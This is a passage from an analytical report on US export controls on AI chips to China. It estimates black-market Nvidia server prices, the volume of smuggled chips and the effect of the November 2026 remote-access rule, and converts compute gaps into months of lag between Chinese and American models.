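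The earliest figures for the B300 server come from Reuters, where Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported on 30 April 2026, in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, that the price had nearly doubled to about 7 million yuan. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried the full report, gives the late 2025 price as about 4 million yuan and the American price as about $550,000, up from around $500,000. The Financial Times found a further rise in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. By late November, Ferreira (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

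| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) | $280,000 to $330,000, implied by the reported markup | 1.5 | Digitimes, from the Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | The Standard, from Reuters |
| January 2026 | H200 | 2.3 million yuan ($330,000) | Not given; Nvidia's price for China was about 1.5 million yuan | 1.5 | Lahiri |
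| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 | Pan and colleagues, for Reuters |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.0 to 2.8 | Tom's Hardware, from the Financial Times |
| Early November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | Up to about 22 million yuan ($3.4 million) | $550,000 | 6.2 | Ferreira |
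| Early December 2026 | B300 | About 20 million yuan ($3 million) | $550,000 | 5.5 | South China Morning Post, relayed by 方 |

The latest multiples depend heavily on which American price is used. Ferreira puts the markup at five to six times, which fits a US price near $550,000. But the Financial Times compared its June figure with a US retail price of nearly $400,000, which makes a $3 million server 7.5 times as expensive in China. The multiple would be lower if American buyers also have to pay extra for quick delivery, which is plausible while memory is short and Nvidia cannot meet demand. If a server available next week cost $1.2 million in the United States, the multiple would be 2.5, still more than twice the premium of late 2025.

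Another weakness is that the recent figures are unverified vendor quotes, which may not lead to sales. A dealer with no stock can quote any price, and Shenzhen resellers said in early December that B300 servers had sold out. The $3.4 million figure is also the top of a range.

Rents are a rough check on whether many buyers would pay these prices. The Standard reported that companies that could not afford a server in April were looking at rentals of up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that was the rent for one B300 server, a purchase price of 7 million yuan equaled 37 months of rent. A price of 20 million yuan would equal 105 months, almost nine years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. So unless rents have also roughly tripled since April, only a buyer with an urgent need or a reason to avoid renting would pay $3 million. The quotes may be accurate for a few such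 buyers but far above what most Chinese companies pay for compute.

### What a premium contains

The economics of smuggling premiums comes largely from research on illegal drugs. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman treated enforcement as something like a tax on dealers, who raise their prices to cover the risk of losing goods or going to prison. The US government had stepped up its efforts against importers and high-level dealers in the early 1980s. Reuter and Kleiman argued that this could raise the retail price of cocaine and marijuana only modestly, because importing and high-level dealing accounted for a small part of that price.

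The same reasoning gives the lowest price at which a chip smuggler can stay in business:

Break-even price = (purchase + handling + expected penalty) / (1 − share seized)

A smuggler's break-even price is the cost per server, including the risk of punishment, divided by the share of servers that arrive. The division is needed because revenue from those servers must also cover the cost of the ones that don't arrive. Suppose a server costs $550,000, and freight, forged papers and middlemen add $50,000. Suppose also that a ring of five people moves 100 servers, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of a punishment they would pay $20 million to avoid. The expected penalty is then $10 million in total, or $100,000 per server, which brings the cost per server to $700,000. If customs officers seize 10 per cent of the servers, the break-even price is $700,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $778,000.

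On these illustrative figures, about $2.2 million of a $3 million price is scarcity profit, which buyers pay because servers are in short supply. No reasonable change to the assumptions makes that profit disappear. For $3 million to be the break-even price, officers would have to seize 77 per cent of all shipments, or smugglers would have to count the expected penalty as $2.1 million per server. For a ring moving 4,500 servers, roughly the number that the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy at the current American price, the expected penalty would total about $9.5 billion.

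The formula shows one way chips differ from drugs. A smuggler who loses a shipment loses what it cost to buy and move, not what it would have sold for. Cocaine costs far less at its source than on an American street, so traffickers can replace a lost load cheaply. A B300 server costs over half a million dollars before anyone smuggles it. Each seizure is therefore expensive relative to the break-even price, though not relative to a $3 million sale.

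Large profits normally attract new smugglers, whose competition pushes the price back towards break-even. If the profit lasts, something must be limiting the number of servers smugglers can get, perhaps a shortage of suppliers willing to divert them or of freight companies willing to carry them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Liaw's arrest in March convinced brokers and logistics companies that the risk had risen, which sharply reduced the volume they diverted. The formula leaves out this effect because it measures only what enforcement costs the smugglers who continue, and enforcement may matter more by frightening others away.

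Scarcity profit also rewards the smugglers who stay in business. Someone who stands to make $2.2 million on a server can offer a warehouse manager $100,000 to look away and still keep almost all of the profit. Tighter enforcement can therefore give smugglers more money for bribes and forgeries even as it reduces the number of servers that get through. Some of the profit also stays in China. If Chinese dealers keep half of it, $1.1 million of the price of each server moves from one Chinese company to another. The AI developer still has less money for compute, which is what matters if the aim is to slow Chinese AI, but an estimate of China's losses as a country would have to exclude that $1.1 million.

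The formula can also be run in reverse, and the result for late 2025 reflects poorly on the controls. A B300 server then cost about $500,000 in the United States and $570,000 in China, so smugglers had $70,000 to cover everything beyond the purchase price. If handling took $50,000 of that and they expected no penalties, they could break even only if they lost fewer than 4 per cent of their servers. They may have bought at a discount, which would allow for somewhat larger losses, but smuggling was still adding very little to the price of Nvidia's best server.

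Rents from that period also suggest that smuggled compute was plentiful. According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times survey in June 2026 found that renting a chip now cost at least as much in China as in the United States. It had previously been cheaper in China because smuggled chips were abundant, so a Chinese start-up could rent banned hardware at home for less than an American start-up paid to rent it legally. For rented chips, the controls were then failing by the cost standard as well as the denial standard.

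### Enforcement, demand, memory and Chinese customs

In China in early 2026, supply fell and demand grew, and either change can raise prices. Reuters' four sources said that B300 prices had been climbing since the start of the year and rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. They linked the scarcity to Liaw's prosecution. Authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own smuggling investigations, which Tom's Hardware says dried up the re-export routes traders had relied on.

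Demand was also growing very fast. The Standard cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of global token use rose from 5 per cent in March 2025 to 32 per cent in March 2026 (tokens are the word fragments a model processes). Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, reported that use of their models in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level. Companies facing that much new demand would have bid up server prices even if smuggling had not declined.

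A worldwide shortage of memory chips also raised prices, but for American buyers as well as Chinese ones. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by 10 per cent in America and 75 per cent in China. At the American rate, the Chinese price would have risen from 4 million yuan to 4.4 million, instead of to 7 million. The other 2.6 million yuan must have had causes specific to China. This calculation slightly understates the effect of memory, because rising component costs also made it harder to switch away from Nvidia hardware, according to one trader who spoke to the Financial Times.

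Beijing caused some of the scarcity. Washington gave Nvidia permission to sell H200s to China in January 2026, but Chinese customs officers held the chips at the border. The 50 per cent premium on H200 servers that month was over Nvidia's own price for Chinese customers. Washington was willing to let them buy at that price, so the premium mainly reflects Beijing's restrictions, though American conditions also slowed the sales. Nvidia was also short of stock. Lahiri cites reports that Chinese customers had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026 when Nvidia had about 700,000 available.

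The freeze also raised B300 prices, since a company that could not get an H200 legally had more reason to look for a smuggled server. But it is a poor explanation for prices after the summer. Fadilpasic reported that Tencent and ByteDance received their first H200s in August, so the legal route was opening slightly, yet the price of a B300 server rose from $1.1 million in June to $2.8 million in early November.

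Prices of older and weaker hardware show how widespread the shortage was. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and the Financial Times found that the price of a server built on it rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, rose from 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* says the card's 96 gigabytes of memory make it especially attractive to AI start-ups. Buyers who triple their bids for a six-year-old chip are short of compute in general, not just paying for the prestige of the newest server. But the price increases could have come from start-ups with more customers, or from companies that had given up on finding a B300.

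The timing of the spring rise makes it likely that enforcement was one of the main causes. How much it contributed is unknown, because estimating that requires data on quantities as well as prices. The number of servers reaching China should have fallen as the price rose if enforcement was the main cause, and risen if demand was.

### The November 2026 rule as a test of displacement

The remote-access rule offers a better test because it targeted only one route. Displacement occurs when a buyer who loses one route turns to another. If Chinese companies can no longer rent compute abroad, they should bid more for smuggled servers and for compute inside China, while the overseas data centres that used to serve them should have spare capacity.

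Renting chips abroad had long been lawful. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Customers of overseas data centres therefore paid no premium for legal risk. Chinese companies also rented on a large scale. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, China Money Network reports.

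BIS had already confirmed on 31 May that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The requirement dated from 2023, but the Trump administration's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left doubt about whether it still applied. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad from other owners.

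BIS announced the new rule on 16 November, three days before it took effect. The rule sets a threshold of about 750 H100s for each data centre's Chinese business. Morrison Foerster describes two details that make it harder to get around. Data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to share work as a single system, and the rule still applies to chips inside foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

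A Chinese company could still avoid the threshold by renting from many operators. If it rented the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators, it would have 14,000 in total, and none of the operators would cross the limit as long as they had no other large Chinese customers. This would work well for answering users' questions, since each site can handle its own share, but badly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The rule therefore restricts training more than it restricts the services Chinese companies run on finished models.

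Within ten days, sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s. Stan relays a CNBC report in which Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributes the surge directly to the rule, as one seller had told the marketplace. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia were trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices there had dipped.

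Inside China, prices rose instead. Rents had been rising since at least April and matched American rents by June. Quotes for smuggled servers rose from $2.8 million in early November to between $3 million and $3.4 million after the rule took effect. Displacement should produce this combination of falling rents abroad and rising prices in China.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Quotes rose by 7 to 21 per cent after the rule, which is within the range that different dealers might quote on the same day. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase from June's $1.1 million to December's $3 million had happened by early November. Some of that earlier rise may have been in anticipation of the rule, which Wiley calls "long-awaited". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury and other agencies had pressed for action for months while the Commerce Department stood in the way. BIS stated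 in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Anyone following that dispute had time to buy servers before the rule came out.

Nvidia's earlier quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business also complicates the test, because it may have caused part of the fall in Asian rents. The quota applied to a data centre's revenue, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A data centre with $80 million of Chinese revenue and $20 million from everyone else could comply by cutting its Chinese revenue to about $19 million, or by keeping its Chinese customers and finding another $63 million of business elsewhere. Either way, it would have started looking for American customers before BIS acted.

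Where the displaced B300s end up will show more about displacement than the first two weeks of prices. Suppose sellers have 4,000 of them, enough for 500 servers. American buyers would pay about $275 million at the factory price, while Chinese buyers would pay $1.5 billion at Shenzhen prices. That difference would strongly tempt an owner in Malaysia whose original plan has collapsed. If many of the chips end up in China, closing the rental route will have increased the supply of smuggled chips, and Shenzhen prices should fall in early 2027. If they go to American companies, Shenzhen prices should stay high, and the United States will have gained some of the compute that China lost.

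Smugglers were still selling the same chips in Shenzhen a week after the rule took effect, which looks like failure by the denial standard. The Washington Post called the trade "open defiance of U.S. export controls" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026). One vendor told the newspaper that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. Such sales are a bigger problem for a government worried about any buyer with a few servers than for one worried about the size of China's AI industry.

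By the cost standard, the same events count mostly in the controls' favour. Semafor had already interpreted the April price as a sign that American restrictions were hurting China's technology industry, while warning that Chinese companies were turning to Huawei. The November rule made a cheap, lawful route harder to use, which should add more cost than raising the price of an already expensive one. Sellers would have had little reason to abandon their plans for thousands of B300s if Chinese customers could easily have kept renting them. But the cost standard also requires an estimate of the added cost, and the Shenzhen price is a poor estimate for most Chinese companies.

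### What the premium does to a budget

A company with $1 billion can buy about 1,800 B300 servers at the American price of $550,000 each, but only 333 at the smuggled price of $3 million. A company that had to get all its compute from smugglers would therefore have less than a fifth as much as an American company with the same budget.

Few Chinese companies are in that position. Most combine smuggled servers with chips they bought legally, rented compute and Chinese-made chips, so the premium applies to only part of what they use. The table shows the effect on a $1 billion budget if everything except the smuggled servers costs the same as in the United States.

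| Share of servers smuggled | Average price | Servers for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $550,000 | 1,818 |
| 10 per cent | $795,000 | 1,258 |
| 25 per cent | $1,162,500 | 860 |
| 50 per cent | $1,775,000 | 563 |
| All | $3,000,000 | 333 |

A company that smuggles a tenth of its servers pays about 45 per cent more per server on average, even though each smuggled server costs five and a half times the American price. The table assumes that the other routes cost nothing extra, which favours China. If rented and Chinese-made compute cost an average of 1.5 times the American price, the same company would pay an average of $1,042,500 per server and could afford 959 servers. More than half of the added cost would then come from rented and Chinese-made compute, which attract less attention than smuggling.

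Servers are also only part of the cost of a data centre, which needs a building, cooling and electricity. Suppose those cost as much as the server does in the United States. A smuggled server and everything around it would then cost $3.55 million, compared with $1.1 million for the American equivalent, a multiple of 3.2 instead of the 5.5 for the server alone.

Today's premium also does not apply to chips that China already has. Epoch AI's count of almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents runs only to the end of 2025, when premiums were between 1.1 and 1.5 on the servers with published prices. Chinese companies can use those chips for years without paying late-2026 prices. A high premium in December 2026 is therefore evidence about how fast Chinese companies can expand, but little evidence about what their existing compute cost them.

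When a company is deciding whether to expand, the price of the next server matters more than the average price of those it already has. Suppose a Chinese company has 10,000 servers that it bought for $5.5 billion, and wants 1,000 more. If smugglers are the only source left, the extra servers cost $3 billion, more than half as much as the first 10,000. The company may well decide that they aren't worth it. The controls would then leave it without the 1,000 servers it wanted, but that loss wouldn't appear in any record of black-market prices because no sale took place.

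## How much computing power gets through and how much delay results

Higher prices slow a rival only if they reduce how much compute it gets. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China, about a third of the country's total compute. Even so, roughly seven times as much AI compute has ended up in the United States as in China since 2022. By most measures, the best Chinese models in mid-2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones, although a compute gap that large ought to put Chinese developers more than a year behind.

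### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced one of the few public estimates of AI chip smuggling into China. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the number smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large quantities directly from server makers and send part of each order on to China. The estimated range is wide because each run of the simulation draws unknowns, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, at random from plausible values.

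CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is close to the simulation's median, but dealers can exaggerate their stock and several can advertise the same server. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and counts in H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The yearly amount tripled from about 160,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to the more powerful Blackwell chips.

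Epoch AI looked at both ends of the trade. On the supply side, it started from its list of alleged diversions, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case and the cloud company Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that total. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China.

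The alleged total includes some chips that never reached China and omits smuggling that was never detected. If half of the alleged total, or 141,000 chips, arrived, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 141,000 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000. At a detection rate of 80 per cent it is 176,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.4 million. These rough figures are close to Epoch AI's supply-side estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based its central detection rate of 25 per cent on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

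On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate for the two years was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an even wider range.

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had estimated 452,000 in April 2025. The three results are similar but not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's demand-side method also borrows from CNAS, so a mistaken assumption about dealers could affect all three.

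Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices and mix of chips in the Super Micro allegations, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, which may explain part of the difference. But the full difference would supply more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median, and it comes from trade with Malaysia alone.

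### A third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's

People can cite the 660,000 figure to argue either that smuggling hardly matters or that it is a serious problem. That amount was about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so stopping every smuggler would barely have changed the American share. But it was also about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, and three times the compute of all the H20 chips China imported before Washington restricted them in April 2025.

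The smuggled share of China's own compute matters more for judging the controls, because they exist to limit China's total. China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Smuggling raised this to almost 1.9 million, an increase of about 55 per cent. Epoch AI's range for the smuggled share of China's compute runs from about a fifth to more than half.

These totals leave out compute that Chinese companies rented abroad. They also end before the arrests of March 2026, so they can't show whether the later jump in prices came with a fall in deliveries.

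### How a compute gap becomes a delay

Suppose the compute in the largest American training runs grows by a factor g every year, and a rival always has 1/r as much. The rival reaches today's American level when its own compute has grown r times over. If that takes T years, then gᵀ = r, and so

T = ln r / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which it updated in November 2026, puts g at 5, and Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6.

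| American compute as a multiple of the rival's (r) | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 | 9.5 months | 8.2 months | 7.4 months |
| 7 | 16.8 months | 14.5 months | 13.0 months |
| 11 | 20.8 months | 17.9 months | 16.1 months |

With g at 5, halving a rival's compute always adds about five months to its delay, whether the rival was level or already far behind. By the same formula, adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to China's other 1.2 million shortened its delay by about 3.3 months. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips give 1.6 and 6.3 months.

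Higher prices can be converted into delay in the same way. A company that pays 5.5 times as much for every server as a competitor with the same budget falls nearly 13 months behind. The buyer with several sources in the earlier example pays an average of 1.9 times as much and falls less than five months behind.

A constant ratio of Chinese to American compute therefore produces a constant delay. If China always has a third of America's compute, it will be eight months behind both this year and in ten years. The delay grows only if Chinese compute grows more slowly than American compute. For the delay to lengthen by three months each year, Chinese compute would have to grow 3.3-fold a year while American compute grew fivefold.

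The same compute gap would mean a longer delay if American compute grew more slowly, which may soon happen. Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Once that share can't rise much further, their compute can grow only about as fast as chip production, which currently grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threefold gap would mean a delay of more than 14 months instead of eight.

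### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American leaders. CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

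p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It then looks for the date when the best American model had the same ability.

On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model had matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen.

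CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), implies a shorter lag of six months. It found that Zhipu's model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking and other cyber tasks, the model matched an American one from February. But the July results list no test of abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest subjects, so some of the apparent gain may come from the change of tests.

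Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, started the loudest argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on a front-end coding test (building the visible part of a website). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

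Estimates of the delay depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. Another blogger, thezvi, guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*.

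Kimi K3's lag appears longer on cyber tests than on the coding tests. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag |
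|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Estimates also differ on whether the lag is growing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in the spring that according to CAISI the gap kept widening. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. The two findings can both be right, because the gap in performance can widen while the lag in months shrinks. If the leaders gain one point a month, a rival six months behind trails by six points.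 If the leaders then speed up to two points a month, a rival four months behind trails by eight.

Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap in scores had shrunk to a record low of 6 per cent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Such percentages add to the confusion because scores bunch together when a test becomes easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test against GPT-5.5's 100, but 46 against 79 on abstract reasoning.

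All these measurements predate the autumn, when American companies released GPT-6 and newer versions of Fable. They also compare release dates, which understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it.

### Why the lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That is a ratio of 7.2 to 1, which the formula converts to a delay of nearly 15 months. The best measurements of the delay for 2026 are about half that or less.

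Shared progress in methods could explain most of the difference. The formula assumes that capability depends on compute alone, so it leaves out gains in efficiency. If both countries benefit equally from a threefold efficiency gain each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year. A gap of 7.2 then means a delay of ln 7.2 / ln 15 = 0.73 years, or 8.7 months, close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4. The same correction reduces the value of the smuggled chips from 3.3 months to about two. The correction would be smaller if American companies kept their best methods secret.

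Kimi K3's lag of about five months still needs more explanation, because in this version of the formula it corresponds to a gap of about 3, less than half the national gap. This is partly because national totals count chips by location. Moonshot trains on rented compute and prefers overseas providers, so much of the compute it uses is outside China and isn't counted in the Chinese 10 per cent.

A country's best developer also can't use all of the country's compute. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. If an American company devotes 5 per cent of its country's compute to a new model and a Chinese company devotes 10 per cent, the American project has 3.6 times as much compute as the Chinese one, even though the United States still has 7.2 times as much as China. The Chinese company would have less compute left for experiments and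 customers, but testing the finished model would not reveal that loss.

Distillation probably accounts for some of the rest. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could cause this, but so could following developers who have already shown what works, or extra training on the skills that popular tests measure. thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its test results are probably better than its practical performance.

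### Signs of a shortage inside Chinese companies

Companies' own difficulties provide evidence of constraint without relying on an index. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips shows that Chinese hardware could not yet replace Nvidia's for training, the hardest task. Other developers seem to have reached the same view. Of the 22 notable models CNAS counted that were built entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. These cases show that switching was difficult, but not how many months DeepSeek lost.

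After Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of the previous daily number, according to an Asia Society commentary that argues for tighter controls. *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success forces cap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3.

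A cap that lasts a few days is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm even a company that has no trouble buying chips. A rush is a harder explanation to accept if a company keeps refusing four-fifths of new customers, since one with money and a free choice of suppliers would normally rent more capacity. Both cases fit the expectation that a compute shortage limits how many people a developer can serve before it limits the quality of its best model.

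Moonshot's plans are the most direct evidence of delay. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all overseas compute (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), citing the same report, adds that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for compute in Europe. One source said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

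A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is no further behind at release. Suppose Moonshot is five months behind on the day it releases a model. After six months without a new one, it is 11 months behind, for an average lag of eight months. With a year between releases, it falls 17 months behind before the next one, and the average is 11. Doubling the interval would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. China's overall lag would grow less if another Chinese company released a better model in between.

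This is still a forecast, and it depends on a complete cut-off. But the new rule allows smaller rentals without a licence, and European data centres may fill part of the gap.

Zhipu's current delay has a different cause, at least in part. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source in The Business Times blamed part of the delay on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on compute could push the release into 2027. Those limits took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain why the model was already behind schedule.

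On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm that, the more efficient design will have made up for some of the missing compute, at least in that model.

### What would have happened without the controls

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, but the index can't be used to determine how much of the eight-month lag the controls caused. The series begins after the October 2022 rules, so it contains no earlier period for comparison.

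American companies also have far more money. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Revenue overstates the difference in spending power, since Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their other businesses. But Chinese developers would probably still buy less compute than American companies even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

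The formula offers a way to separate money from controls. If an American company has b times the budget and a Chinese one pays m times as much for each unit of compute, the gap is b × m, and the delay is

T = (ln b + ln m) / ln g

The delays from the two causes add together. If b is 4, m is 1.9, and the effective growth rate of 15 replaces g, money accounts for 6.1 months of delay and the higher price for 2.8, for a total of about nine. In this example, a Chinese developer would be six months behind without any controls, and the controls add almost three months.

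The controls may matter more than that division suggests, because they can also reduce Chinese developers' budgets. When Zhipu turns customers away for lack of chips, it loses revenue that could have paid for its next model. But the controls may matter less if the shortage has led Chinese engineers to methods they would not otherwise have found.

The lag in months has not clearly grown in four years of tightening rules. Critics can cite this against the controls, and it would be a strong objection if the rules had steadily reduced China's compute relative to America's. But during those years smuggling tripled in a single year, Nvidia sold China nearly $18 billion of H20s, and Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. A steady lag is equally consistent with controls that held the gap roughly constant and controls that had no effect.

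Better data on chips and their users would improve estimates of r. CNAS suggests that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner, and that owners abroad regularly prove their chips are not in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring compute providers to identify their customers. To separate the effect of compute from that of distillation, analysts would also need to know how much compute went into each leading Chinese model and how much of its training data came from American models.

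The November 2026 rule allows a useful comparison between Moonshot, which depends heavily on overseas rental, and Chinese competitors that rely more on chips in China. If Moonshot falls behind them in 2027, lost compute is a likely reason, since American safeguards against distillation affect all of these companies. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling from Google's and Meta's models, and companies differ in how much they rely on distillation.

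In July, before the rule, scaling01 extended existing trends and predicted that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from early November to late February 2027. The same method gave 7 March 2027 for Chinese developers as a group, with a range from late December to mid-June. If Kimi K4 arrives in mid-2027 and Moonshot releases nothing comparable before then, the company will have missed even the late end of its range by about four months. A trend based on a handful of releases is weak evidence of how China would have progressed without controls, but scaling01 published the forecast before anyone knew what the rule would do.

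## How long earlier technology controls delayed their targets

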